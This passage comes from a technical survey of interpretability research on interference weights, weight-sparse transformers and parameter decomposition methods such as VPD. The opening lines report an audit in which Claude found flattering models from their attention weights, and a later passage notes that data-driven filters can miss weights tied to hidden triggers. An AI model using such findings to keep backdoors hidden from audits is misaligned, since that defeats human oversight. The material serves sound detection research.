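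One approach had shown what a head copies, and the other had shown where it copies from. Kundu tested only three pairs of models, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the six attempts are not independent. Kundu had also given Claude the table linking tokens to vectors, which Astra may not have had. The heads Claude named from the weights may still contribute to the flattery, because Kundu tested only where they attend and did not remove them to see whether the behavior changed.

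## Whether a single weight has a fixed meaning

Claude picked out the flattering models by finding heads that copied answer labels unusually strongly. That approach works only if large weights reflect what the model does, and large connections between individual features often don't. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the connections between those features share the same limited space, and some large connections exist only as a side effect of that sharing.

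### Five features in two dimensions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this side effect in a very small network. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, using a matrix W. It then tries to recover x with the same matrix, its rows and columns swapped (Wᵀ), and a constant b:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Putting the first line into the second gives

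x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

WᵀW is a table of virtual weights. The entry in row i and column j is how strongly input feature j affects output feature i. Since the network should return every feature unchanged, the ideal table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

The network can't reach this ideal if h is shorter than x. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and each entry of WᵀW measures how much two of these directions overlap. The entry is zero only if the two are perpendicular. A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, so five features in two dimensions must overlap. If we space them evenly around a circle, each row of the table contains these five numbers in some order:

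1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

W contains only ten numbers, but they produce 25 virtual weights, and the task needs just the five on the diagonal. The other 20 are interference. With b = −0.31 and every active feature at 1, the network gives these results:

| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

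When one feature is active alone, the constant and the ReLU remove the interference but also weaken the output. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network fails to output either and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. Such mistakes do little harm if they are rare. In the first model that Olah and colleagues trained, each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so any given pair was active together on only 0.04%.

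The network's output is better when features 1 and 2 occur together than when feature 1 occurs alone, because their overlap is positive and each strengthens the other. If they usually occurred together, that overlap would be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and finds that overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal. So even in this tiny network, whether an off-diagonal entry helps or harms depends on which inputs occur as well as on the weights.

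### Why size is a poor guide

The useful entries in the five-feature table are easy to spot because they are the largest. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, in which 128 input features affect 128 output features through a 16-dimensional layer. The useful weights and the interference overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. Researchers at Anthropic had seen the same overlap in a language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

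Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to define interference. One counts the difference between each observed weight and the weight the network would ideally have as interference. The other removes a virtual weight and counts it as interference if the network's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions, falls or stays the same. Both definitions require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

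The first definition also assumes that each connection has its own ideal weight, but features can share a weight. Suppose a network stores feature A as positive values of a single number and feature B as negative values, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a weight of 2 for A to a weight of 2 for B would give 4. Olah and colleagues see this as a problem for methods that split weights into a sum of parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that nobody has tested whether such methods separate real connections from interference when the interference is known.

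### A large weight to a word that never follows

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary English and code. They left out the usual rescaling steps, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term.

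The model has 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Writing out every connection separately gives about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the original number of parameters:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to next-token scores | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features to next-token scores | 16.8 million |
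| Attended token or position to next-token scores, for four heads | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to transcoder features, for four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, for four heads | 104.9 million |

All of these connections pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions, so training can't set them independently.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes correctly by adding "E" after "IN". None of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The top-ranked continuation is "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model outputs "E" because it is the only continuation with a fairly high score on all three.

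The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next-token score is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Nothing in that text would lead the model to learn this connection if training could set each virtual weight separately.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To identify such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measure two things. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of some next token, they estimate it as

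effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p · (1 − p)]

Here s is the activity of the source, which is 1 when "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. Suppose the weight to "utions" is 3 with p = 0.00001, and the weight to "E" is 1 with p = 0.2. When "IN" is the current token, the effectiveness of the first weight is about 0.000045 and that of the second is 0.08. The smaller weight is about 1,800 times as effective because changing the score of a nearly impossible token hardly changes the probabilities. In the real model, the weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

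Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, measured in units called nats. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p · (1 − e^(−s·w))), plus s·w if the target really comes next

For the invented weight to "E", the first term is −0.135, so removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 whenever another token follows "IN" and raises it by 0.865 whenever "E" does. If "E" follows 20% of the time, removing the weight raises the loss by an average of 0.2 − 0.135 = 0.065, so the weight is helpful. In text where "E" followed only 10% of the time, the average change would be 0.1 − 0.135 = −0.035, and the same weight in the same model would count as harmful. For "utions", the second term never applies, so removing that weight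 always lowers the loss slightly.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also capitalized and easy to pronounce after "IN".

Large weights are helpful for some features and misleading for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and led to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights led to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

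Large weights can also cancel out. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in repeated declarations in code. Its largest positive weights from the current input come from positions, but position also affects the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. Recordings of both inputs across 271 passages confirmed this. The weights from the current input alone would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks location in the text. Attention to tokens such as "public" pushes the feature toward activation in code, while strong negative weights keep it mostly inactive on other kinds of blank space.

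### How much of the model is interference

Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, and that probability fell by about 7%. When they removed the smallest weights first, the loss rose much more for the same number removed.

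This is a large reduction, but 15% of 331 million weights is still about 50 million, for a model with one layer. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, made performance much worse.

A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect at all. The share with a statistically clear benefit was still tens of percent, but most of these weights help very little. The most helpful 2.4% account for an estimated 90% of the total benefit. Keeping them would mean keeping about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Reaching 99% of the benefit would take the most helpful 13.6%. These estimates are based on adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

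Turner and colleagues suspect they are listing the connections between the wrong things. If 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them, connecting every token in the first group to every token in the second takes a million virtual weights, but a single connection between the two groups could express the same rule. If such groups exist throughout the model, most of the remaining weights would be redundant. Nobody has yet found a set of groups that achieves this.

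Better filters exist for toy networks. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the network with 128 features and trained a ranking of its virtual weights, keeping a different number of weights at each training step. The top-ranked weights alone achieved a lower loss than the complete network, so removing interference improved it. Unlike removing weights one at a time, this ranking accounts for how they interact. It is not yet known whether it would make the language model much sparser, given how many of that model's weights help a little.

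### The filter needs text

Researchers can compute virtual weights without running the model, but they have to run it to find out which ones matter. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness across about 537 million tokens and helpfulness across a billion, although they had trained the model on only about 98 million. They needed this much text because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the average is close to zero. The filtered description of the weights therefore depends heavily on recorded activations.

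Like activation recordings, the filter misses the effects of inputs that are not in the sample. In the formula for effectiveness, s is zero whenever the source is absent, so a weight from a token that never appears in the sample scores zero, however large it is. If that token is a hidden trigger, the filter removes the weights that could reveal it.

Safety researchers also may not be able to ignore interference. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely matters much less for alignment than the real weights do, but they say they aren't fully convinced. Interference weights are still part of the network, and the right input can activate them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links them to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In the five-feature network, an attacker could trigger a false report of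 feature 2 by supplying features 1 and 3 together. Helpfulness is a poor measure of this danger because it averages over ordinary text, while an attacker chooses unusual inputs.

### Networks trained with few connections

Another way to avoid interference is to train a network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

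They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) that could still perform it when every other node was frozen at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, the circuits found this way in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well. Performance on a task was badly damaged when they removed its circuit's nodes and kept the rest of the model.

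One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model predicts.

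The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think one could find a circuit this small from the weights without any examples of the task. Even in this circuit, some nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the cutoff is 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. A flat list with one open bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the model predicts one.

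This method can't work for long lists. With two open brackets among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict only one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model and found this failure, as they expected. Extra open brackets earlier in the text raise the average, so they should cause the opposite error. When Gao and colleagues put such brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model predicted two closing brackets.

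The explanation predicted behavior on inputs unlike those that produced it, which is strong evidence that it is right. The result isn't purely static, however, because Gao and colleagues needed examples of the task to find the circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out further nodes with another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples.

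### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Part of this gap is likely to persist because chips process solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

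Frontier models therefore can't be studied this way yet. Gao and colleagues suggest training a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

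A shortcut is to train an ordinary model and then delete most of its weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70% or 90% of the weights in image classifiers, then retrained the models to recover accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups. But the circuits for recognizing particular classes, such as alligators, contained slightly more nodes than before, and they had fewer weights only because the whole model did. So sparse weights don't guarantee simple computations, at least in image models made sparse after training.

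### Small circuits that the model does not use

Even in models trained to be sparse, a small circuit can be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. Drori then checked whether these circuits worked the same way as the full model.

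Drori searched a language model for a circuit that continues sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he", and about 10 nodes were enough. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsense, so that "is" should follow a sentence with a male name and "when" a sentence with a female name. The search still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, with only about 30 nodes. The model had never learned this task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

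In another case, the complete model used attention to find the name in the sentence, but the circuit spread its attention evenly and relied on components that respond only to names. Some nodes also changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the complete model.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. In the examples Drori used to find circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so the rule "choose the opposite of the second name" also worked. The complete model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that followed this rule and failed when the genders matched. The searches differed only in their random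 starting values and the order of the examples.

Part of the problem is the rescaling step. Removing nodes shortens the vectors in the residual stream, and rescaling then enlarges what is left, so a few weak signals can produce a confident answer. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger and generalized better in one model but worse in another.

Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also departed from the original method by setting removed nodes to zero instead of their average. The findings don't overturn the bracket circuit, since its predictions held in the complete model, but they mean that small size and good performance aren't enough to show that a circuit is real.

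A search that removes thousands of nodes at once has many chances to find removals whose effects happen to cancel, so a commenter on Drori's post suggested a stricter test. An opponent would choose which discarded nodes to put back, trying to make the circuit fail. If the discarded nodes don't matter, the circuit should keep working.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed a sample of weights one at a time, ran the model on text like its training data, and noted where the predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current word is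 'import' or 'from'".

To score a guess, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only on tokens where the guess was true, and separately only on tokens where it was false. If the first restoration undoes 90% of the rise in loss and the second undoes 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight passed if its best guess scored at least 0.75 and was true on no more than half of the tokens. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

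| Model | Text used to write the guess | New text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the column for new text. The difference is clearest on the strictest test, which almost no weights in the dense models pass. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also fail it, so they lack a reliable description. Most of the sparse models' weights are interpretable only if we count the zeros, which do nothing and so need no explanation. Among the weights that affected the loss most, about a quarter passed in the sparse models.

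Like the digit neuron from this study, a neuron in Drori's sparse model does more than its activations suggest. It is active on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Its 20 most influential input weights include six that respond to such verbs and three that suppress the neuron on "thought", "believed" and similar words. The neuron also has weights for punctuation and for "would" and "could". The activations show only the sum of these effects. However, some descriptions of individual weights were weak. The one for "would" and "could" scored only 0.27.

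A weight's stored value is constant, but its effect may depend on text several words away, even when the weight has one clear description. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best guess based only on the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. A guess that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

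Python functions that check nearby words can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights that failed may still have a simple role. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. These descriptions explain only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

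## Splitting a network's weights into working parts

Many weights lack a clear description because each takes part in several computations. Parameter decomposition addresses this by splitting each weight into a sum. A weight of 0.5 might be 0.3 from one piece of the network plus 0.2 from another. Each piece spans a whole matrix and ideally does one recognizable job.

### Rank-one pieces

The usual piece is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers vᵀ. Like the terms in the CLIP example, it reads from one direction and writes to another, but here v is the input direction and u the output direction. A decomposition expresses a weight matrix W as a sum of such pieces plus a remainder Δ:

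W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one terms, but never into more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. It therefore can't separate the mechanisms of a network in superposition, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

The network that stores five features in two dimensions shows why. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, so singular value decomposition gives at most two terms, but the natural parts are the five columns, one for each feature. Piece 1 keeps the first column and sets the others to zero, piece 2 keeps the second, and so on. The five pieces add up to W exactly.

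When only feature 1 is active, piece 1 alone outputs 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, exactly as the full network does. Putting back any of the other four pieces, fully or partly, doesn't change the output, because the constant and the ReLU remove everything they add. A faithful decomposition also includes the effects of interference. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the full network wrongly outputs feature 2, and reproducing that mistake takes pieces 1, 2 and 3.

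Researchers look for pieces that meet four aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- On that input, removing the others, partly or completely and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Under the third aim, two pieces that cancel each other out both count as needed. If one raises a word's score by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. Without this aim, someone could also invent a separate piece for every training text, each producing the right output for that text, and add one last piece to make the sum come out right. Each text would then need only one piece, but the pieces would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. The third aim rules this out because it allows pieces made for other texts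 to stay switched on.

### Three methods in fifteen months

Braun and colleagues published the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each piece could span every matrix in the network. For each batch of inputs, APD used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to the output. It then ran the network with only the top-ranked pieces and adjusted them so that the network's output would match the original.

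On the five-feature network, APD recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but made them about 11% too short. It also separated 100 functions that another toy network computed with only 50 neurons. But each piece took as much memory as the whole network, and the researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces to keep. Gradient estimates of what a network depends on can also be badly wrong.

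*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A small trained function, rather than gradient estimates, predicts which pieces matter on each input. SPD tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted not to matter, so nobody has to fix the number of active pieces beforehand. On the five-feature network, the recovered columns were less than 1% too short.

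SPD also contradicted an earlier APD result on the network with 50 neurons. APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into about 100 parts, one for each function, but SPD found that the network uses it as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues now believe the APD result was wrong because of a poor choice for the number of active parts. A decomposition can evidently look convincing and still be partly wrong, even in a network the researchers designed themselves.

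Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the two-step circuit for completing repeated sequences in a toy model, and found parts of GPT-2 small's weights that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

Random removal was too weak a test for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that a deliberate search could still pick combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal wrecked the output. Suppose 1,000 such pieces each change a score by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward, so that together they cancel out. Scaling each piece by a random amount typically moves the score by only about 0.1, but removing the 500 that lower it raises it by 5.

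Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes this kind of search in training. It also adds a penalty that discourages one piece from doing several jobs.

### One step of VPD training

VPD repeats the following steps 400,000 times:

1. Run the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens. Record its output and the activations that enter each matrix.
2. Feed these activations to a second network, the causal importance function. For every piece and every token, it estimates a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it doesn't.
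3. Multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the piece stays whole. If g is 0, then m equals r and can take any value. The remainder always has a g of 0.
4. Choose the values of r in two ways, at random and with an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts them to make the output as wrong as possible. Run the model with each set of scaled pieces and compare its output probabilities with the original ones.
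5. Adjust the pieces and the causal importance function to reduce five penalties.

| Penalty | It grows when |
|---|---|
| Random removal | The output changes under random values of r |
| Adversarial removal | The output changes under the adversary's values of r |
| Importance | The estimates g are above zero |
| Frequency | A single piece matters on many tokens |
| Remainder | The pieces don't add up to the original weights |

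The adversary keeps its values of r between batches and changes them only slightly with each one. Since each batch contains different passages, the adversary has to find flaws that recur across texts and can't exploit the peculiarities of one passage.

The frequency penalty is necessary because a rank-one piece can still have two unrelated functions, one when the incoming vector points along v and another when it points the opposite way. Splitting such a piece in two lowers the total penalty. For a piece that matters on n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n), which is about 4,484 for one piece that matters on 500 tokens and about 3,986 in total for two pieces that matter on 250 tokens each.

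The causal importance function is itself a transformer with eight layers. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model they used it to explain.

### Two hundred pieces per token

That language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of these parameters, and left out the tables that link tokens to vectors. Only 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces mattered noticeably on ordinary text. On average, the model needed 205 pieces per token, or 2.1% of those 9,972.

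The next table shows how well different sets of pieces predict text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

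The last row matters most for interpretation, because an explanation of one prediction includes only those pieces. Using only those pieces lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. They capture much of the model's behavior but miss most of what it learned in the later part of training.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, under all three ways the researchers counted the parts. The comparison was not quite fair, because VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

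When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its clear lead. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, versus 0.42 for VPD. But they had trained on clean activations from the original model. When transcoders of this kind received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD was much more consistent, staying between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test.

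The researchers compared how easy the parts are to interpret by showing a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. VPD parts scored better than features of transcoders trained on the final output.

VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many available pieces. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counted somewhat differently from the 9,972 above), whereas the number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder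 eight times larger. The figure for the smallest and largest VPD runs was 2.7%.

The number of pieces is stable, but which pieces VPD finds varies between runs. When the researchers changed only the random starting values, the directions that VPD's pieces read from and write to had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 between runs. By this measure, VPD is less consistent than ordinary per-layer transcoders, which scored 0.81. Critics have faulted sparse autoencoders for also finding different features on each run. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, no single list of pieces is the definitive set of mechanisms, although each could still be an accurate description.

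### Attention spread over several heads

VPD works the same way on attention matrices as on MLP matrices. Earlier work usually treated the attention head as the unit of analysis, but a VPD piece can span all the heads in a layer.

The second layer has six heads, one of which attends mainly to the previous token. The researchers traced this behavior to one query piece and one key piece, which matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The connection between these pieces is present in several heads and is strongest for tokens a short distance apart. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no clear effect. Several heads therefore share the pair of pieces behind this behavior, and studying only the most obvious head would have missed part of it.

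The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, and this interaction matters on 16% of tokens. Different heads use this pair to look back over different distances, which could help the model keep track of open brackets or lists.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of these verbs, but usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because the key pieces it interacts with respond to those words. After "she" or "they", it is still active but typically unnecessary. The mechanism is rather crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

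### "The princess lost her crown"

The model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "The princess lost". To explain this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when an adversary scales the other pieces that were active on the prompt. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece influenced the others, much as an attribution graph does for transcoder features.

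The strongest influences follow two routes. In the first, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries a signal for "female" to the position of "lost". Removing the last piece on this route from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". In the second, MLP pieces detect that "lost" is a verb and raise the probability of pronouns that could follow it.

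The full graph had 150 pieces. When the researchers searched without the adversary for a set that works by itself, they found one with six pieces, nearly all from the two routes. It gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than the model itself did. But when an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to keep, that probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces can produce the answer but don't fully explain it, because the model also has to suppress routes that lead to other words. This resembles Drori's finding that small circuits in sparse models can perform a task in a way the model does not. Even the 150-piece graph is incomplete, since the adversary could lower its probability for "her" to 44.3%.

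A similar prompt, "The prince lost his crown", gave a graph of 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared in the princess graph at the same positions. The researchers also found a six-piece version of this graph. With only those six pieces, the model predicted "his" on the princess prompt, which suggests that it defaults to "his" unless something signals a female subject.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

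If a piece really does one job, changing it should change one behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but seldom to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of these and changed what it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". If d is the direction that raises the score of the token "o", the edit replaces

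u·vᵀ with −α·d·vᵀ

where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this piece's reading along v is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel. The edit needed no further training, and the model did begin to complete emoticons with "o".

The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. They measured how much each edit disturbed other predictions when both gave "o" the same probability. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less.

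The hand edit is therefore not yet the better tool where examples are plentiful, but the researchers could say before making it what it would do and why. They admit that they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. Most behaviors may not be so neatly separated.

### Why VPD is not static analysis

VPD combines static weight analysis with activation analysis. It splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but a matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so VPD chooses among them by running the model on text and checking which pieces it can remove. Its training processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model itself.

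Activations enter the analysis at other points too. The causal importance function takes them as input. A language model labeled each piece from up to 30 example passages, and some of its labels failed to capture what the pieces were doing. Even the measure that Bushnaq and colleagues call "static interaction strength" between attention pieces depends on data, because it uses each piece's average activation to determine whether the interaction is positive or negative.

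VPD avoids the main weakness of decomposing one layer's activations in isolation, because it evaluates every piece by its effect on the final output. Its pieces also stay within the original architecture, unlike a transcoder's features, so any combination of them is a version of the same network with different weights.

But VPD still depends on the text used to train it. Almost 29,000 of its 38,912 pieces hardly ever mattered on that text. If a mechanism responds only to an input missing from the text, its weights are still in the sum, either among those pieces or in the remainder, but nothing in the training would gather them into a single piece. Anyone who examined only the 9,972 pieces in regular use could overlook them.

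### Where the decomposition breaks down

The main weakness that Bushnaq and colleagues report is that a more persistent adversary can still defeat the decomposition. They measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones after different numbers of search steps:

| Steps taken by the adversary | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
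| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore have a very large effect.

Robustness matters because it would let researchers combine explanations. If one text needs pieces 1 to 3 and another needs pieces 3 to 5, then a model with pieces 1 to 5 should handle both, as long as the extra pieces do no harm. Researchers could then build up from single prompts to an account of the whole model, which attribution graphs have struggled to provide. But perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. In the example with 1,000 tiny effects, an adversary can always select the ones that push in the same direction, even if the model makes no real use of them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness to require.

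A list of pieces also doesn't explain how they work together. The pieces add up to the network's weights, but their effects don't necessarily add up, because nonlinear functions come between them. If two pieces each contribute 0.8 to a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1), either one alone produces nothing, while both together produce 0.6. The princess graph reduces each such interaction to a single number that holds for one prompt. A rough early measurement suggests that most strong interactions are within groups of related pieces or involve a few pieces that are nearly always active. That would make the interactions easier to explain, but the researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

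Grouping the pieces is also difficult. One mechanism may need pieces from several matrices, but the current method groups only pieces that matter on the same token. It would miss many mechanisms that work across tokens, such as the circuit for completing repeated sequences.

The single weight that doubles two features at once raises the question of whether sums are the right form at all. Olah and colleagues suspect that a shared weight is sometimes closer to the largest value that any of the features needs than to the total, and they name APD as a method that assumes a total. Suppose one computation needs the weights (2, 1, 0) and another needs (2, 0, 1). Their sum is (4, 1, 1), but a network that shares the first weight would store (2, 1, 1). We can still write this as a sum:

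(2, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

However, each computation now consists of two pieces, one of which it shares with the other computation. Olah and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to treat a perfectly shared weight as its own piece, but they find this less natural when features overlap only partly and need different values. A matrix can always be decomposed into a suitable sum, but their objection casts doubt on the claim that the resulting pieces match the network's own mechanisms. So far, the argument rests on toy models.

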